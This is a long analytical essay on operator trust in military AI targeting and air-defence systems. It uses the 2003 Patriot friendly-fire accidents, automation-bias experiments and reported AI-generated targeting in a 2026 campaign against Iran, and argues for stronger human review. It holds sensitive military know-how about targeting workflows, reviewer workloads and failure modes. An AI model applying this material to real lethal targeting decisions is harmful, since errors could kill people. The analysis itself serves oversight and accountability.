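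**Who answers for mistakes.** Fear of blame can change how certain an officer needs to be before firing, even if the officer's opinion of the classifier stays the same. Suppose the force regards a wrong shot as nine times as bad as a right one is good, which implies firing only at 90 per cent certainty or above. If an officer also expects a court martial for any mistake, and this makes the personal loss 19 times the gain, the officer will wait for 95 per cent. An officer who expects blame mainly for overruling the software may accept labels with a certainty well below 90 per cent.

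The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, cited by RUSI, argues that nobody needs to trust AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and humans can be held responsible for its failures. This is an attractive way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't solve the problem for the officer, who must act before an inquiry can establish fault.

### Experiments with transparent agents

Developers often try to improve reliance by making a system more transparent. One framework, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, separates information into three levels, which cover what an agent is doing or proposing, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome, including the uncertainty. A program at the port might first propose turning launcher two towards track 41. It could then add that the track is the fastest object heading for the fuel store, and finally that the object will be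 in range in 70 seconds and has a 25 per cent chance of being a helicopter.

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-UxV Management*, tested agent transparency in a simulation. Participants acted as operators directing several kinds of uncrewed vehicle from a computer. For every mission, an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant worked with all three levels of transparency, so the researchers could compare each person's results across the levels. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

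In later work on such interfaces, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding a display of uncertainty did not raise trust further. Like Mercado and colleagues, they found that people could benefit from more transparency without a higher workload. Average trust may not change even when the display works well, because a good display of uncertainty should lower trust in weak recommendations and raise it in strong ones.

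An explanation can also make people accept more recommendations without helping them tell good ones from bad. For example, if 70 of 100 recommendations are right and operators accept 70 per cent of both the right and the wrong ones, they accept 49 right and 21 wrong. If a persuasive explanation raises both rates to 85 per cent, they accept 59.5 right and 25.5 wrong on average. Their share of correct decisions, counting correct rejections, rises from 58 to 64 per cent, which looks like an improvement.

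But if each wrong acceptance does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the net result worsens from −140 to −170, in units of B:

before: 49 − 9 × 21 = −140

after: 59.5 − 9 × 25.5 = −170

Experimenters therefore need to report acceptances of right and wrong recommendations separately, and a military buyer needs to weigh them by their consequences.

These studies support showing operators the system's reasons and uncertainty, at least in a form they can read quickly. They are weaker evidence about a crew under attack, because people in a simulation face no real danger and know that no one will die if they choose the wrong plan.

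### Why measures of trust disagree

The most common way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* describes a questionnaire by Körber with items on a system's competence and reliability, how understandable and predictable it is, and its developers' intentions. Separate items are useful because an officer may think a classifier is accurate but have no idea why it chose a label, and a single score from 1 to 10 would combine the two opinions.

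In the studies that Hancock and colleagues analysed, researchers almost always measured trust by asking people about it once, after an interaction. A single answer can miss a collapse and recovery in trust during the session. People also don't always act as they say they will.

Researchers can study trust through behaviour, for example by counting how often operators override a system. Overrides are relevant to safety, but the rate alone can mislead. Suppose two officers each review 100 labels from a classifier, of which 90 are correct. One officer rejects all ten wrong labels and accepts the rest. The other rejects nine correct labels and one wrong one. Both override the classifier ten times, and both acceptance rates match its accuracy, but only the first officer can tell when it is wrong. To distinguish the two officers, testers need to know the correct answer for every label.

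Gaze and response time help show how a person reached a decision. An officer who looks at the original image for eight seconds may distrust the label or find the image unusual. A quick acceptance may reflect confidence, haste or an easy case. An officer might accept 95 per cent of labels during a raid, barely glance at the images, and still report low trust on a questionnaire. All three measurements could be accurate if the officer distrusts the classifier but has no time to check it.

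In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a separate study of an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles, people seemed to find the interface less usable when it showed uncertainty, yet they performed better and relied more on key parts of it. A developer who looked only at the usability ratings might have removed a useful feature.

*Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* notes that models of trust usually start from either yes-or-no decisions or ratings on a scale. A yes-or-no decision hides the strength of a belief. If two officers accept any label they think is at least 90 per cent likely to be correct, one who puts the chance at 91 per cent and one who puts it at 99 per cent will both accept it. Testers could learn more by repeating the exercise with higher and lower stakes to find the level at which each officer starts to refuse.

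According to RUSI, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme aimed to model and objectively measure pilots' trust in AI during dogfights. But its best-known public results concern flights and software. The safety pilots never had to switch off the agent in the dogfights, which may mean that they trusted it, or only that it behaved safely while they watched it closely.

Public evidence about trust from operators doing their real jobs is scarce. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 articles related to trust in autonomous weapons, published between 2013 and 2023, and classed 26 as position papers and only three as surveys. One of the three covered the attitudes of the American public rather than those of operators. The US armed forces may have better data, since DoD's test manual lists user trust among the things programmes should measure, but recent public accounts of fielding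 give the number of users more often than measurements of their trust.

The closest civilian comparison is with people who have used the same automation for years. *Understanding Is Key* is an observational study of an automated control system that had run parts of the British railway for several decades. It related operators' use of the system to the trust they reported, and it warns that almost all earlier experiments took place in laboratories with simulated work. Railway operators are in one respect a better model for military crews than laboratory participants, because their work has real consequences, but they don't face an enemy choosing when and where to exploit a weakness in the software.

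### The dispute over what should ground trust

In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025) describes three competing grounds for trusting military AI. Engineers look for technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering and success in laboratory tests. Lawyers and compliance officers look for explainability and human control. Operators want evidence that the system is reliable and easy to use in the field. Plummer, a former US Army officer and defence official who now works for an advocacy group, wants the operators' standard to be decisive.

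He argues that a system can pass every formal review and still fail in use. He proposes that Congress require an operator trust assessment before an AI system enters production or operational use. DoD's chief digital and AI officer would settle conflicts between the three standards. Units would also get money and authority to test systems themselves and report directly to vendors.

To show that operators' trust is more than a feeling, Plummer suggests asking whether a system works with poor communications, reduces mental effort, fits into a command post without specialist help and fails gracefully. Engineers can test all four, so his proposal is partly a demand for more realistic technical tests. It also overlaps with operational testing, which already uses trained crews. He objects that programmes can pass most major reviews without meaningful input from operators. Requiring programmes to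 measure trust would address this objection only if someone with authority acted on the results.

Operators can learn only so much from experience. If a track leaves the screen and nobody finds out what it was, the officer doesn't learn whether the label was right. Months of successful use also may not show how a classifier will perform when an enemy tries a new approach. Plummer would measure operators' trust partly by adoption, but crews may use a system because they were ordered to, because it is convenient or because the older one was removed. A program office that gets credit for high trust scores also has an incentive to raise them, even among crews who already trust the system too much.

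Technical assurance can cover rare conditions that no single crew has met, but only those that testers thought to include. Legal compliance limits what a force may do, whether or not its operators are confident. A port could reasonably require a measured error rate, a legal review and an exercise that tests whether crews accept correct labels and reject wrong ones. The pass mark for the exercise should be based on the quality of the crews' decisions, with their stated trust recorded as well.

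### When a system writes plans

In *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, Pfaff (2026) argues that reliability is a suitable basis for trusting a classifier but a poor one for trusting a system that generates plans. In principle, someone can check whether an object classified as a drone was one, and retrain the classifier if it was not. A plan cannot be checked this way, because a failed plan may have been the best available and a successful one may have relied on a false pattern in the data.

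Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which do not. Counting enemy launchers is a puzzle, while predicting what the enemy commander will do with them is closer to a mystery. The decision threshold is hard to use for a mystery because nobody can state p with confidence, even after many tests of the model.

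He also repeats an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Whether this holds depends on how much their attention drops. If a program makes errors in 5 per cent of cases and staff catch 80 per cent of those errors, errors get through in 1 per cent of cases. If an update lowers the error rate to 3 per cent but staff relax and catch only 60 per cent, errors get through in 1.2 per cent of cases. If the update instead lowered the error rate to 0.5 per cent, fewer errors would get through even if staff caught none, though those errors might do more harm if staff had also stopped preparing for them.

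Pfaff would replace reliability with "cognitive fit", a judgement about the whole group of people, software and procedures in a particular environment. Commanders would ask whether the group detects and presents the relevant information, produces plausible explanations, and revises them when they prove wrong. They would repeat the assessment in each decision cycle to see whether the group's understanding was diverging from events.

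This describes what a headquarters needs from a planning agent better than a single accuracy score does. But Pfaff's essay sets no passing scores and reports no experiment in which fit predicted better decisions. Reliability is also still useful for parts of a plan. Whatever the enemy intends, software can check whether the ships have enough fuel and whether a target is within range.

A headquarters could test the rest by changing the situation during an exercise. For example, the organisers could let the staff and the planning agent build a plan around an attack from the north, then introduce growing evidence that the attack will come from the south. They would record how long the staff took to question the original assumption, whether the agent's later options still depended on it, and whether a second staff working without the agent noticed the change sooner.

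## Whether operators catch errors at operational speed

An identification officer whose trust in the classifier is well calibrated can still approve a wrong target. To correct a machine, the officer needs enough time, information the machine hasn't already used, an understanding of where it tends to fail, the authority to refuse, and a control that stops it. If one of these is missing, the other four may not help. If each is present 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the officer has all five only about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

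A logged approval is weak evidence of supervision, because an operator can approve a recommendation without evaluating it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) uses "positive human control" only for firing decisions based on conscious problem solving, not for uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation. American diplomats have similarly said of weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgment (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

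The best-documented failures of this kind are two accidents with the US Army's Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003. Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers rather than using machine learning, but its crews had much the same job as the port's officer. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

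### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. Their system's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence after getting no reply to a coded radio query known as IFF (identification friend or foe).

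The IFF check gave the operators less independent evidence than it seemed to. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile. Its other criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

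The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't display, so the crew didn't know the aircraft wasn't answering queries. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Mode 1 might also have failed if the Tornado's IFF had lost all power, but the inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

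The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry considered that a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The British and American findings differ in emphasis. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot battery and its rules. The defence minister, Ivor Caplin, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The British account is more useful for preventing another accident, because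 repairing the transponder would have left the next aircraft with a fault exposed to the same broad criteria and isolated battery.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, some units kept their launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. This improvised safeguard contributed to the next accident, according to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

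On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile but found one of the F/A-18s, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

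The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), citing Central Command's summary, gives a different account. One battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre ordered two launches.

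The two versions conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. Central Command said no discipline was warranted, while Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Both statements could be true, since a board's recommendation isn't a final decision.

In both accounts, the operators lacked knowledge they needed to correct the mistake. If Central Command is right, they treated agreement between two batteries as confirmation, although both may have been reacting to the same misleading signal. If Hawley is right, the director had authority and a control, but misunderstood or forgot what the control would do in automatic mode. In that case, a clear warning that "ready" meant "fire" might have saved the pilot.

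### Why the crews relied on the software

Hawley reports that a contractor's engineer told him the company had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an older system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could reasonably let the computer run the battle there, but Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where its software was much more likely to misidentify an object.

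The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises DoD, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid 41,000 coalition sorties in 2003. With about 60 batteries deployed, it estimated that there could have been millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, software that made a fatal mistake in only one per million would still cause two accidents. The two accidents that did happen were 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American batteries. That share was high because real threats were rare, which is also why most of the port's "hostile" labels are wrong on a quiet day.

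The software also did what the Army had bought it to do. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. It called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but criticised IFF, the links between systems, and largely automatic operation that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war.

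Crews had little practice at questioning the system. In a 2003 briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already revealed misclassified tracks, but this information never reached operator training. The Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills" and described the system as too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

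Hawley isn't a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. The causes of an accident are also easier to see afterwards than beforehand. The cases are strong evidence that trained crews can fail to correct a confident system, but the public inquiry summaries don't report how often other Patriot crews stopped a wrong engagement, so the cases don't provide a failure rate.

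### What changed afterwards

After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force's first change was to bar Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

Engineers later gave Patriot a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It requires an operator's explicit consent to an engagement, so crews no longer have to put the launchers on standby as a safety catch. The British inquiry's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

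Training changed less. Instructors added cases like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that the Army still reassigned soldiers before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for military AI to be certified before contracts are awarded. It argues that the conditions for oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service. The Patriot case only partly supports that argument. The narrow field of view and the broad criteria came from decisions made before the battle, but Weapon Safe shows that engineers can add a missing control later, although people's habits and postings proved harder to change than the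 software.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Accident investigators can find signs of it, but researchers running an experiment can vary the machine's advice and measure what people do.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest such experiment in a security setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and reported it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants tried to identify aircraft, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and descriptions of the adviser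 as highly competent also affected how much participants relied on the advice.

A short introductory course could therefore make matters worse by making suspicious crews overconfident. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people different amounts of knowledge about AI, and those who knew more may have differed in other ways too.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had participants identify targets as enemies or civilians in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw images briefly, identified each target, and then heard whether a robot agreed before making a final decision. Although the robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their identifications in most of those cases, and their performance became substantially worse.

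Neither sample consisted of trained military crews. Officers know their equipment and have practised the task, which should help them notice errors. They also work under orders, for long hours, with people they may be afraid to contradict, which could make them more compliant. The experiments show that unsupported human review can fail badly, but they can't be used to estimate how many errors a Patriot crew or a targeting staff would catch. To estimate that, testers need trained crews on their own consoles, with known errors arriving at several rates.

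### Maven in the campaign against Iran

In 2026 the United States used AI-supported targeting on a scale that makes it urgent to know whether operators catch errors at operational speed. War on the Rocks, an American defence commentary site, reports that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. It also reports 13,000 strikes over 38 days, which it attributes to Pentagon data. It gives no source for the 1,000 targets, so that figure is less well supported. The figures also count different things, since several strikes may hit one target and staff may never attack some of the targets the software generates.

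One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours has about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people splitting the targets have about 29 minutes for each. The table applies the same calculation to the other rates in the commentary, two of which are faster. Project Maven claims to have reached 5,000 targets in a day, and intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

| Workload | Time per item, one reviewer | Time per item, 20 reviewers |
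|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in a day | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in a day | 17 seconds | 5.8 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

Twenty reviewers means twenty on duty at all times, which takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. The commentary doesn't give the number of reviewers in the campaign, and the results depend on that number more than on anything else in the table.

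Even with that number, we couldn't tell from target counts how carefully people checked. Planners may have studied an air base for years before the war and needed only to confirm on the day that nothing had changed. A hundred of the 1,000 targets might be shelters on that one base. An average of 29 minutes could also include an hour spent on a command bunker and 20 seconds on a lorry that was about to drive away. Reviewers need independent information as well as time, because rereading the software's own summary for half an hour wouldn't give them a way to check it.

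The most recent public test results that War on the Rocks found are from 2024, when Maven correctly identified objects 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. The software may have improved a great deal since then. Object identification is also only one step in nominating a target, so these results don't mean that 40 per cent of the targets in Iran were wrong.

A rough calculation shows what a good review can add. Suppose the software makes 100 nominations, of which 60 are right, and an analyst who judges each one independently is correct 84 per cent of the time. On average, the analyst approves 50.4 of the right ones and 6.4 of the wrong ones, so about 89 per cent of the approved targets are right. If the analyst instead approves everything because the list looks authoritative, only 60 per cent are right. In both cases, the staff could report the same number of nominations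 and the presence of a human reviewer.

Neither the target total nor the strike total comes with a count of errors. To judge the reviewers, an official investigation would need to publish how many nominations they rejected, how many of those rejections were correct, and how many mistaken strikes had passed review. It would also have to distinguish errors in the software's output from outdated intelligence, a bad order or a missile that missed, because each needs a different fix.

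### Testing the remedies

The most promising remedy is to show reviewers something the software hasn't used. At the port, the label could appear next to the original image, the flight plan and a list of the evidence behind it. If the list included "no IFF reply", the officer would know that another unanswered IFF query adds little. The Tornado inquiry's view that a wider picture would have helped the crew supports this approach. But extra evidence takes time to read, and too much of it may make an important contradiction harder to find.

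A forced pause helps when new information arrives during it. The Tornado inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. When the target is a building and the only evidence is one old photograph, a 20-second pause gives the reviewer nothing new, and 1,000 of them take 5.6 hours of reviewers' time. A better pause would last until a second sensor had reported or the officer had opened the image.

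Some designers want reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's. That preserves a record of their independent judgment, but participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments also answered first, and most abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed. A port could send such disagreements to a second officer who hasn't seen the machine's label.

Staff can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among real nominations, as in the regional headquarters' risk assessment. Planted errors may also raise the catch rate, because they give reviewers a reason to keep looking. Hawley quotes the general who asked for his investigation describing a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Suppose one nomination in 200 is wrong. If staff add nine planted errors to every 200 nominations, reviewers meet an error about once in 21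 nominations, and their workload rises by 4.5 per cent.

The measured catch rate applies only while staff keep planting errors. If they stop after a week, reviewers will probably become less alert than they were during the test. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because reviewers may learn to spot an obviously wrong location and still miss a school that an old database lists as a barracks.

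A headquarters can limit reviewers' workload based on how long a proper review takes. If each review takes ten minutes and reviewers work 45 minutes in every hour, 20 reviewers can handle 90 targets an hour, or 2,160 a day. The reported first-day total would fit within that limit, but 1,000 decisions an hour would need about 222 reviewers on duty. A limit gives reviewers enough time for each target but doesn't ensure that they check it carefully.

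Limits on how many vehicles one operator supervises should leave more spare capacity because problems arrive together. They should be based on the busiest minutes rather than the average hour. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, one operator can in theory supervise ten. But when three need help at once, the third waits a minute, and at 20 metres per second it flies 1.2 kilometres while it waits.

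The Defense Science Board recommended training Patriot crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", according to Hawley. His team later tried a course in which soldiers from an operational unit did deliberate practice on difficult cases with expert instructors, and reported positive results. Units gained access to extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. Crews need to practise refusing plausible recommendations and find out afterwards whether they were right, so an annual lecture on automation bias would be a poor substitute. They also need to repeat the practice after major software updates, because the software may then fail in different situations.

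### When review adds only delay

How much human review helps depends on how often the machine is wrong. Supporters of faster automation object that people are slow and make mistakes of their own, so review could lead to deaths without preventing errors. But on the port's quiet day, 294 of 484 "hostile" labels were false. If an officer catches 80 per cent of the false labels and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the true ones, review prevents about 235 mistaken shots and blocks about ten correct ones.

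In a mass raid with the civil corridor closed, perhaps only ten labels in 1,000 are false. The same officer prevents eight wrong shots but also blocks 49.5 right ones. If the delay lets 3 per cent of the remaining drones through, another 28 right shots are lost. Review does more good than harm only if the harm of a wrong shot is nearly ten times the benefit of a right one. That is slightly above the ratio of nine used for the officer's decision rule, and the objection is correct in such cases. Although Hawley criticises Patriot, he accepts that large missile attacks require near-autonomous operation because people closely supervising each engagement would be overwhelmed.

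Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If the port's officer approves almost all the planted errors, the owners should remove the nine-in-ten catch rate from their assurance case. They should then either fix the review or judge the weapon as if the officer weren't there.

But a crew can't safely use automatic fire for missiles and careful review for aircraft if the software decides which is which. Patriot's software had labelled both aircraft lost in 2003 as missiles, and the same wrong labels gave the crews a reason to hurry. The port's commander should therefore switch to automatic fire on other evidence, such as a raid warning from a separate radar network and confirmation that the civil corridor is empty. The commander would then make the decision before the raid arrives, when there may still be several minutes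 to check it.
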